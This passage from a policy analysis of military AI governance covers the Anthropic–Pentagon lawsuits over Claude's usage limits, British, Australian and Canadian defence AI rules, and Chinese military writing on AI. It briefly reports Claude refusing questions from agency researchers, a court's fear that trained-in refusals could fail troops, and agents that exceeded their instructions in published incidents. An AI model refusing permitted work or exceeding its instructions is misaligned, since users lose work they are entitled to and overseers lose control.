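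Reliability is only part of Anthropic's case for the limits. If it were the whole case, the company should be willing to drop them once the models improve. But Anthropic also told the department that removing them would contradict its deeply held values, and Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies in an essay published in January. These are political views, which he is entitled to hold but which give him no special authority over defence policy.

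Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides therefore claimed to agree about what the military should do at present, but disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the department to it. Parnell's assurance is not binding, and the department can rewrite its own directive on weapons. If it did, "all lawful uses" would cover whatever the new directive allowed, without further negotiation with Anthropic.

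### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had made designations under two laws. In California, it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces. It also asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

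Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition, that the government had punished it for its public criticism, and that it had a constitutional right to notice and a hearing beforehand. She also found that the section did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that her judgment made the block permanent. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

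The government's technical case had largely collapsed by then. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The government later abandoned the claim that the company had such access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was a loss of trust, which the memorandum tied partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

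The D.C. Circuit had taken a different approach in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial control of how the department obtains AI. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority held that a supplier needs no hostile intent to be a risk, because FASCSA refers to the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the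 company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant.

The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, it could also train its contractual limits into a future version, and a defence system might then fail when soldiers needed it. This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic having secret access to deployed models. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence behind this fear: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would breach its terms.

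Lin had examined what appear to be the same events and gave them little weight. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the refusals. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a contractor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, so two minor incidents were enough to meet its test.

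The difference between the statutes explains why one designation could fail in court and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. Lin pointed out that the department claimed to fear covert changes to Claude regardless of the contract, so accepting the term would not have removed the risk. She also noted that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. Her account of the motive fits the documents better. The department was free to stop buying Claude because of the contract term, but Anthropic's refusal does not explain a ban on unrelated business or a risk assessment that discusses press coverage.

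Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. She thought Congress meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

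The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive, a small sample.

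### Decision sovereignty

A more technical response to the dispute is to design military systems so that any supplier's terms matter little. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control over six parts of any AI-supported decision. They argue that a person in the loop is not enough, because the supplier may already have determined which options that person sees.

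They list several ways a supplier can gain influence without meaning harm. It can build its policies into a model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold the information needed to explain a refusal. Staff may also come to expect only what their usual model will do. The table applies the six parts to Claude as it stood before the dispute, based mostly on Lin's findings.

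| Part of the decision | What the state should control | Who controlled it with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The department, except for the two barred uses |
| Routing | Which model does a task, and what replaces it | The department, but with no second frontier supplier on its most secret networks |
| Version | When to adopt, keep or reverse an update | The department, which tested each model before approving it |
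| Constraint | What the software refuses to do | Largely Anthropic, through training |
| Audit | Records of what the model did | Not Anthropic, which could not see prompts; how well the department kept records is unclear |
| Action | Final approval | The department |

By this measure the department had more control than its public statements implied. It was weakest on refusals and on replacements.

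Wei and Shu's remedy is to treat models as interchangeable parts. Each model would return its answers in a common format to a state-owned software layer. That layer would choose which model to use, apply the state's restrictions, send doubtful cases to a senior person and keep a log. If a supplier withdrew, the layer would switch to another model or a simpler fallback. Wei and Shu's test for buyers is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The department would probably have failed this test in February 2026, since both Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition.

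The design would help with withdrawal and sudden updates. It would help less with refusals, because a state-owned layer can reject a model's answer but cannot make the model produce one that its training prevents. The only remedy is to use another model, which may have been trained similarly. The proposal is also untested. It is a simplified version of a framework whose internal methods Wei and Shu keep secret, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. A department whose Responsible AI Division had three people would need many more to build and maintain such a layer.

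One of Wei and Shu's requirements is that a model's output must never trigger an attack by itself. This would bar Claude from lethal autonomous warfare, as Anthropic wanted, but the state would set the rule, as the department wanted. Their design has no comparable safeguard against domestic surveillance, since an agency with complete control over its models could still use them to watch the country's own citizens.

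### Whether several suppliers would have settled it

On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. Frontier suppliers make the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, but until May only one, presumably Anthropic, was approved for those networks.

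If there had been eight suppliers in 2025, the department could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought elsewhere. No one would have needed the Defense Production Act, and it would have been harder to argue that one company's limits endangered troops. Competition would probably have resolved the dispute over the purchase, but it might not have stopped the government from punishing Anthropic, because Amodei had already offered to leave quietly and Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of the company.

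Formal approval also doesn't make eight models interchangeable. Staff have to connect each one to systems such as Maven, test it on military tasks and learn how it fails. If every supplier released a new model every three months, eight suppliers would produce 32 models a year to evaluate, or one every 11 days, compared with four a year from a single supplier. With 30 days to field each model, testers would be working on two or three at any time. War on the Rocks reported that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match the new list.

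The government's lawyers made this difficulty worse in July, when they told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. If that is right, a supplier that has signed "all lawful uses" could also train in restrictions that nobody notices. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic had shown itself willing to restrict its models. That justifies more suspicion of Anthropic, but hardly an exemption from testing for the other suppliers.

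The number of suppliers also doesn't settle who should set the limits. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump ordered the department to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology. The eight suppliers may compete on price and quality, but under that order they can't offer different rules on use. If all eight had refused the same two uses, the department would have faced the same dispute again. That is plausible, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

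### Why critics of both sides look to legislation

The article in War on the Rocks faults both parties. It calls delegating core policy decisions to private companies problematic, but argues that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of proper use. This reasoning leads easily to the view that Congress should write the limits.

Anthropic's terms are a poor substitute for a law. The company wrote them privately, gave the military a looser version than its commercial customers and offered to drop most of the remaining limits. Another company could set no limits at all. Executive discretion has a similar weakness, since Hegseth changed the meaning of Responsible AI with one memorandum and his successor could change it again. Both courts interpreted laws about purchasing and the rights of a supplier, without deciding whether a model should choose whom to kill or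 search the records of a whole population. The D.C. Circuit left it to the Secretary to balance the risks of new technology.

A statute setting usage limits would meet much of what each side asked for. Elected representatives would set the limits, as the department requires, and the limits would bind all eight suppliers and every later Secretary. The statute would not require new contracts, because "all lawful uses" excludes whatever Congress forbids.

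Some objections to legislation are serious. "Mass surveillance" is hard to define without either covering ordinary intelligence work or leaving out the purchase of commercial data. A ban on autonomous weapons could prevent a ship from defending itself against missiles that arrive faster than a crew can react, unless Congress wrote an exception. Congress might also permit the disputed uses, and Anthropic would then have to accept the result or leave the market. Enforcement would be difficult too, because the evidence of how soldiers and analysts use Claude is in prompts on classified networks, and inspectors would need clearance to read them.

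## Rules and capacity in Britain, Australia and Canada

The effect of legal limits on military AI depends on the people who apply them. Britain, Australia and Canada, American allies with smaller armed forces, have all written down how their defence ministries should use AI. Britain has a long directive, and a senior officer in each part of its ministry must ensure that people follow it. Australia published shorter rules in March 2026, and Canada published a strategy in 2024. All three have joined Additional Protocol I, so, unlike the United States and Israel, they have a treaty duty to review new weapons before using them.

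### Britain's strategy and principles

The UK Ministry of Defence published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in June 2022. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) lists the strategy's four objectives: to make the ministry "AI ready", to adopt AI quickly and at scale, to strengthen the British defence AI industry, and to influence how other countries develop the technology.

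A companion policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, added five ethical principles. Officials must weigh a system's effects on people, make clear who is responsible for it, and ensure that those who work with it understand it well enough. They must also reduce the risk of unintended bias or harm, and be able to show that the system is reliable and secure. The principles resemble the Pentagon's from 2020 and are just as general. The ministry took another 29 months to issue detailed rules.

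### How the British directive works

The UK Ministry of Defence issued rules on AI in November 2024 in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The publication applies across the ministry and the armed services, and uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that help to plan missions, and language models used in personnel work. It does not cover search engines or low-risk uses of office assistants.

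The ministry chose not to list permitted and forbidden systems. It believes almost any concept could comply if people build and use it properly and keep "meaningful human control" over it. A list would soon have gone out of date, but without one, critics can't show that the rules ban a particular type of system.

For example, a team working on a program that picks out vehicles in drone video must seek legal advice at the start. It must also assess the ethical risks, based on how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. The resulting rating determines who can approve the project.

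| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole ministry, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The branch's own leadership, which can delegate the decision |

The rating reflects the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. This is common practice in risk management, but it means that a team's confidence in its own safeguards determines how senior their reviewer is. If the team counts an operator's check of each vehicle as a strong safeguard, for example, the project might drop from severe to moderate. The branch that wants the software could then approve it, even if operators under pressure would accept nearly everything on the screen. The ministry says AI in weapons merits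 special attention, but it requires teams to refer such projects to its central AI policy unit only where the ethical risk is high enough.

Testers must then try the program on data it was not trained on, in all the conditions it was designed for. They must also show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. Once it is in service, staff must monitor its performance and withdraw it if it goes outside acceptable limits.

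Each branch must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that these checks exist. When the program passes from its developers to the Army, for example, the Army's senior officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year the branch's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of assurance, with evidence an auditor could check. Designers must also analyse how the work is divided between people and software, to prevent gaps in accountability.

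The directive is much vaguer about who will do this work. When the ministry issued it, no AI role had a set competency profile. The directive advises large projects to have an ethics manager and independent assurance but does not require them, and the manager can be someone who already looks after safety or quality. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that cannot comply are to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for project teams, the ministry has since produced a toolkit for the risk assessment but has not released it to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot see how a team arrives at the rating its project needs.

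Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of the JSP 936 directive in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and how people work with AI. They regard the directive as a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational skill, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Because they studied the text and not actual projects, they can predict problems but cannot show how often they occur.

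JSP 936, for example, requires staff to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate", which matters because a model can pass its tests and then become less accurate as an enemy adapts. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that purchasing contracts do not yet reflect this duty and that Britain has no separate route for buying AI. Britain could also face a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *AI in defence*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that suppliers' limits on use may clash with operational need.

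### What the two parliamentary committees found

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems began work in January 2023, heard 35 witnesses and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had given evidence, wrote in an article also titled *Proceed with caution* (2023) that the committee found the ministry's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". The committee had also not yet found the openness that the ministry claimed.

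The committee wanted the government to turn its slogan into practice, help the public understand autonomous weapons and give Parliament a larger role in decisions about them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee also wanted human oversight at every stage of a weapon's life and a ban on AI in nuclear command, Army Technology reported. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, said the purchasing system needed a "complete reset" before it could handle such weapons.

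The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, published in February 2024, addressed the 36 conclusions and recommendations in turn and described work already under way. Ministers refused the committee's request for an official definition of an autonomous weapon system. Without a definition, Parliament will find it hard to oversee these weapons, because the ministry can always say that a particular system doesn't count as one. A definition can, however, go out of date or constrain negotiators. JSP 936 followed nine months later and met part of the demand for practical rules.

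The House of Commons Defence Committee studied whether the forces could develop and use AI, and left the ethics of lethal weapons to the Lords. A sub-committee held three hearings in February and March 2024. The general election that July interrupted its work, and a new committee published the findings in January 2025. The new committee described a "say-do gap", in which ministers and commanders called AI transformative but few projects got past small trials. The 2022 strategy had given every part of defence six months to write its own AI plan or give AI a prominent place in its other plans. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The ministry had also missed one of the strategy's few firm deadlines, which was to provide cloud computing for secret material by the end of 2022.

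The committee found responsibility "diffuse". The strategy states that AI in defence has no single owner. The Defence AI Centre was meant to be the focal point, but its head was a one-star officer (brigadier level) who could not direct the Army, Navy or Air Force. Industry witnesses were unsure where the centre was or whether it had offices. The committee wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, who commands all the armed forces, to take the lead. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, had warned that an official in charge of AI alone would produce many conferences and little that worked.

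The committee found very little information about what skills the ministry thought it needed and asked the ministry to map the shortfalls. JSP 936 had begun requiring competent staff at every stage two months earlier. The forces collect large amounts of data that could train or test models, but developers often cannot get access to it. Some of the data is classified or badly labelled, and small companies wait a long time for security clearances. The ministry's programme to modernise its computing was also late.

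The purchasing system was designed for ships and aircraft. Stringer described lawyers arguing over a 20-year contract before a supplier delivers one large machine, whereas in Ukraine a drone design may last only weeks before the enemy learns to defeat it. In 2024 the ministry adopted a procurement model of fielding a basic version quickly and then improving it. The committee welcomed this but thought it too early to judge.

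The finding that Britain adopts AI slowly is well supported. Several of the witnesses worked for companies that sell to the armed forces, including Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin, and would gain from faster buying. But academics and retired officers described the same delays, and James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, agreed that the ministry was not at the highest level of preparedness. The committee's call for the ministry to become more comfortable with risk is less well supported, because the committee chose not to invite evidence on whether lethal systems could be safe.

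The Lords wanted more care and the Commons wanted more speed. Both can be right about the same ministry, because buying AI well and checking it well require the same engineers, data and secure computers, and a ministry that lacks them will do both badly.

The government's reply to the House of Commons Defence Committee, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), appeared on 4 April. Four days later the defence minister Lord Coaker told the Lords that the ministry had over 400 AI-related projects and programmes, according to the ministers' written answers reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

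### The ministry's report on itself

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) reports on the first year of the new system. It is the ministry's own account, in which officials summarise statements that the senior officers each wrote about their own organisations.

By then 17 bodies had appointed a senior officer, from the Royal Navy to the agency that runs the ministry's oil pipelines. More than half had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics. Several had added the JSP 936 checks to approval processes that staff already used, which is probably better than creating a separate bureaucracy. An ethics panel with outside experts, some of them critical, had met ten times since 2021.

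The ministry called its progress "formative". All the senior officers raised the shortage of qualified and experienced staff in their statements, and the ministry described it as the most significant challenge. The senior officers make sure that other people build, test and certify systems, so their value depends on the staff the ministry says it lacks. Some relied on specialists who helped them alongside their main jobs. Contract terms varied between organisations, and some bodies knew too little about AI to judge what suppliers offered them.

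The shortage was foreseeable. In May 2024, six months before the directive came out, officials told the panel that responsible AI "is not free" and needed money for training and technical checks (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024). In September, the senior officers were still working out where to find the resources to coordinate the work (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024*, 2024).

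The admission about staff is more reliable than the praise around it, because officials have little reason to invent a weakness. The claim that governance matches the level of AI activity is hard to reconcile with a shortage in every organisation. The report ends with a promise to carry out its "recommendations" but does not list them. The ministry did not publish how many systems had received a risk rating, how many it rated severe or how many it had stopped. In the United States, by contrast, GAO reported that three of the ten posts in the Responsible AI Division were filled.

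A rough calculation using invented working times gives an idea of the staff required. If each of 400 projects took a specialist two weeks a year to assess, and one in ten also needed six months of independent testing, the work would take 1,840 weeks, or about 41 full-time people. If every project needed the longer test, it would take roughly 250 people. A ministry with tens of thousands of civilian staff could afford the smaller number, though it might struggle to recruit them. Some of the government's best testers work elsewhere, at the UK AI Security Institute.

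Hiring outside help has limits too. In October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard said that AI bought from companies must meet the same standards as the ministry's own, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. JSP 936 warns that this can be harder than with ordinary software and that teams may need extra staff to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, which introduces a study by two British research centres, reports that supply of and demand for independent checking services are both limited. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for developers and suppliers, which saves specialists time but cannot replace them. The law firm Burges Salmon regards it as a useful sign of what the ministry expects.

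### Australia's accountable officer

Australia's government-wide AI policy does not apply to defence, although the Department of Defence may choose to adopt parts of it, according to Australian Government Architecture. The department's own rules are in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). They cover the department, the armed forces and the agency responsible for Australia's nuclear-powered submarines, from research on a system to its retirement. Use of AI must be lawful, follow five principles much like Britain's, and have controls that match the risk.

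The distinctive rule is that every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for its actions and outcomes. The department states that "accountability cannot be transferred to a technology". An officer who delegates a task remains accountable for it. When a system moves from purchase into service, the outgoing officer must record its risks and limits, accept them and pass them on before a new officer takes over. The department must document the transfer.

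Suppose the navy buys ship-classification software that the developers trained on too few fishing boats. The purchasing officer hands it to an operational officer, and a year later a crew acts on a wrong classification. The operational officer is accountable for the system at that time, while the purchasing officer is still accountable for having accepted poor training data. Dividing accountability this way makes an accountability sink less likely, but only if the records are good and someone investigates. The settings list post-incident reviews as a possible control, but they don't specify who must order one, whether the public will see it or what happens to an officer found at fault.

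The department gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers. They know the system best, but many also want it to succeed. The Defence AI Centre, set up in 2024, has a similar conflict because it is meant both to accelerate the use of AI and to develop ways of monitoring compliance. The settings include no equivalent of Britain's approval levels or annual statements, and no deadlines or staff numbers. For outside scrutiny, they rely on existing bodies such as parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for the intelligence agencies, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security.

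Naming an officer also doesn't establish what the software did or on whose authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that would tie each system to a legally identified person and check its actions against legal terms as it runs. They list practical testing of the idea as an open question. Their paper also supports the reply to Sparrow that launching an unpredictable machine can itself be reckless, since agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents. That strengthens the case for putting a person's name to each system, as Australia does.

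### Whether Australia's forces are outrunning their rules

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), published by a Canberra think tank, argues that Australia's armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can govern it. It finds AI in almost every part of the roughly A$425 billion of planned investment in military capability by 2035–36, from undersea surveillance to air defence. It identifies three dangers. Faster warnings can push leaders towards escalation before they have a full picture. Operators under pressure are prone to automation bias. A rival such as China might also mistake an undersea sensor network for a way to hunt its nuclear-armed submarines.

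It proposes a remedy for each. Software used in a crisis would stop at set points until a person had reviewed its recommendation. Defence would keep records that let an auditor reconstruct important decisions made with AI. Australia would also publicly declare which decisions it will never automate, as the United States and China have done for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The spending figures cover whole weapons and networks, in which AI may be a small part, so they show how widely the forces plan to use it but not how fast. The article gives no figures for the people who check AI, so the claim that governance is falling behind is plausible but unproved. It also cites Article 36 as the source of a duty to use human judgement in targeting, but that duty comes from other rules in the same protocol. The proposal for auditable records is the strongest of the three, because an Accountable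 Officer cannot be held to account without evidence. Compulsory pauses suit decisions about mobilising forces, which take hours or days, better than they suit air defence.

Defence officials give a more reassuring picture. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas introduces a podcast interview in which two of them describe AI as a decision aid that leaves commanders accountable. That is a statement of policy, and the article in The Strategist is about whether the policy would hold under the pressure of a crisis.

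The Australian Department of Defence also funded a project at the Australian National University, led by the political theorist Toni Erskine, on how AI could affect decisions to go to war. The project considered software that advises leaders and systems that might respond to an attack automatically. One worry is that leaders would defer to analysis they couldn't question and gradually lose the habit of making such judgements themselves. The 2026 settings only partly address this, because they apply to the software Defence uses to prepare advice but do not bind the prime minister and cabinet, who decide whether to go to war. An Accountable Officer could therefore be held responsible for a flawed forecast, but not if cabinet trusted it too readily.

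### Canada's institutional problem

Canada is home to some of the world's leading AI researchers, so its armed forces have access to the technology. Robert Engen, a historian who reviewed Canadian defence AI for a research group at a German military university, concluded that the forces' structure, history and culture held them back more than technology did.

Separate service projects, promotion rules and slow purchasing can each delay the adoption of AI without anyone deciding against it. Where the army, navy and air force run separate projects, they cannot easily share data or specialists. A service that promotes people for commanding ships and battalions gives an officer little reason to spend ten years on software. Past purchases have also been slow. Canada cancelled a replacement for its Sea King helicopters in 1993 and did not retire the last of them until 2018. An institution used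 to that pace will find it hard to buy a model that goes out of date in months.

In *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Canadian defence department largely accepted the point about structure, acknowledging that AI work was fragmented between commands. It aimed to make the organisation "AI-enabled" by 2030, with plans for ethics, training and partnerships. In 2025 the government promised to raise military spending quickly to NATO's target of 2 per cent of national income and created an agency to speed up large defence purchases. These steps deal with money and, in part, with structure. Culture is likely to change more slowly. The forces have also been short of people for years, which makes it harder to spare any for testing software.

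Engen's diagnosis also applies to countries with more rules. In Britain, witnesses including James Black of RAND Europe, who co-wrote the government's scoping study on military AI, told the Commons committee that the Army, Navy and Air Force sometimes tackled similar problems separately. The committee concluded that the ministry needed a change of culture more than a new strategy.

### Who answers, who checks and with what staff

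Australia assigns responsibility most clearly, with one named official accountable for each system at any moment. Britain divides responsibility between a project's owner, the branch's senior officer for AI and, for the riskiest projects, the Second Permanent Secretary. More people can therefore object to a project, but after a failure each could blame another. Canada's commands had run their own projects before its 2024 strategy set a direction for the whole organisation.

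Britain has the most developed internal checks, because a risky project must go to someone outside the team and each branch must account for itself every year. Australia leaves more to the Accountable Officer's judgement. But in both countries, people inside the defence ministry carry out nearly all the routine checks. Parliamentary committees can call witnesses and publish criticism, but they can examine a system only after officials choose to tell them about it.

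Staff numbers are the hardest to compare. Britain has admitted a shortage without giving its size, and Australia's policy settings do not cover staffing. Canada's shortage affects its armed forces as a whole.

### Whether detailed rules help without the staff

Detailed rules can do harm when there are too few people to apply them. A minister who sees a signed statement of assurance may approve a system that nobody has tested properly, when without the statement they might have asked more questions. Forms also use up the time of scarce specialists, who might spend a week documenting a personnel chatbot instead of checking software that recommends targets. Small companies may give up on a customer if they cannot afford its paperwork.

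A short set of rules avoids some of this. A capable Australian officer can concentrate on the two or three risks that matter in a particular system. But a careless officer has just as much freedom, and outsiders have little to judge either officer's work against. After an accident, an investigator would have to argue about whether the controls were "proportionate", a term broad enough to justify many different choices.

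Britain's JSP 936 requires annual statements, so 17 organisations had to report on their own readiness, and all of them identified the same shortage. A statement of principles would probably not have produced these reports, which give Parliament something specific to pursue. The directive also gives junior officials grounds to refuse an impatient commander, because a "must" is easier to cite than a value such as reliability. Detailed rules without enough staff are therefore probably better than few rules, provided that the ministry is honest about the requirements it cannot yet meet and assigns its specialists to the most dangerous systems first.

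It is unclear whether Britain meets those conditions. JSP 936 sorts projects by risk, which helps set priorities, but teams rate their own projects on the assumption that their safeguards work. The cover note allows gaps as long as teams plan to close them, and the ministry has not published a list of the gaps. It promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a first review was due by November 2026. It would be most useful for the ministry to publish how many of its 400 or more projects the approval process has rejected, restricted or sent back. Zero would suggest that the checks are a formality, and publishing the total would not reveal military secrets.

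## China's military and the control of AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published nothing like Britain's directive or Australia's policy settings on AI. Outsiders have to infer how the PLA governs AI from military journals, its newspaper, purchase notices and the fate of its generals. The Communist Party's tight control of the army gives leaders a reason not to hand decisions to machines, but it also discourages officers from reporting bad news to them.

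### Who governs military AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Communist Party rather than the Chinese state. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest body. Political officers serve alongside commanders, and Party committees within units share in major decisions. The commission oversees the bodies that direct military research and buy equipment, and it writes the regulations they follow. No equivalent of the US Government Accountability Office publicly audits their work. China has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so it must review new weapons for legality, but little is public about how the PLA reviews software.

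*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes how the Central Military Commission has almost emptied. The commission has had seven seats since 2017. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of a vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who ran operational planning. By August only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field, remained. Lim thinks Xi either accepts the damage in exchange for loyalty or sees the commission as largely ceremonial, because operational authority now runs through him and his personal staff.

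Xi Jinping wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls the stage of modernisation that depends on AI "intelligentization", and much of the technology comes from civilian companies. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state encourages the army and civilian industry to share technology and people. In a RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) expect the PLA to borrow inventory software from factories and perhaps self-driving software for supply trucks. Some of the buying is public, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, or about four a day.

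A Chinese developer seems very unlikely to sue the Central Military Commission over a contract term, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Yet when Google loosened its limits on military AI in 2025, an official PLA social media account condemned the company and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

### What Chinese defence writers call problems

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET review, gives the most detailed account of Chinese specialists' doubts. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the rest came from civilian universities or gave no affiliation.

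Chinese military experts worried a great deal about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that staff recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitised it, so other units could not use it to train AI systems. China has not fought a war since 1979, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a model trained on exercise data may behave differently in battle.

The writers also criticised testing because nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it may face, experiments are expensive, and the PLA lacked common standards for judging the results. Many distrusted systems whose reasoning they could not follow, and some feared automation bias or a loss of control that might escalate a conflict. Most of these concerns would be familiar to Pentagon testers.

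Authors who openly criticise the PLA can damage their careers, so Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author urged China to develop better sensors, for example, he took this as evidence that the existing ones were inadequate. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it may exaggerate the problem, since armies with good sensors also want better ones.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals and on official media such as PLA Daily, the army's newspaper. For some articles they could read only an abstract. They found that data was still scarce, especially for underwater operations and air combat. Writers also discussed the people using AI more than before. They worried about officers who know too little about it, about "hallucinations" (false statements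 that a model presents as fact), and about errors so unlike human ones that users do not think to look for them. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that a model cannot take responsibility for actions, so its users must set up clear ways of assigning it. Australia's rule on Accountable Officers also assumes that a model cannot take responsibility.

The two reviews differ on escalation and loss of control. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could make war between major powers more likely or harder to contain, whereas Wang and colleagues found little discussion of these risks. The searches may explain much of the difference, which does not necessarily mean that the PLA has stopped worrying. Bresnick's keywords paired AI with terms such as "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would bring up articles about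 escalation. The RAND team relied heavily on engineering journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, where few authors would discuss it. Wang and colleagues also say that the discussion may take place in classified journals, or that the PLA may leave it to civilians.

### The commander's last word

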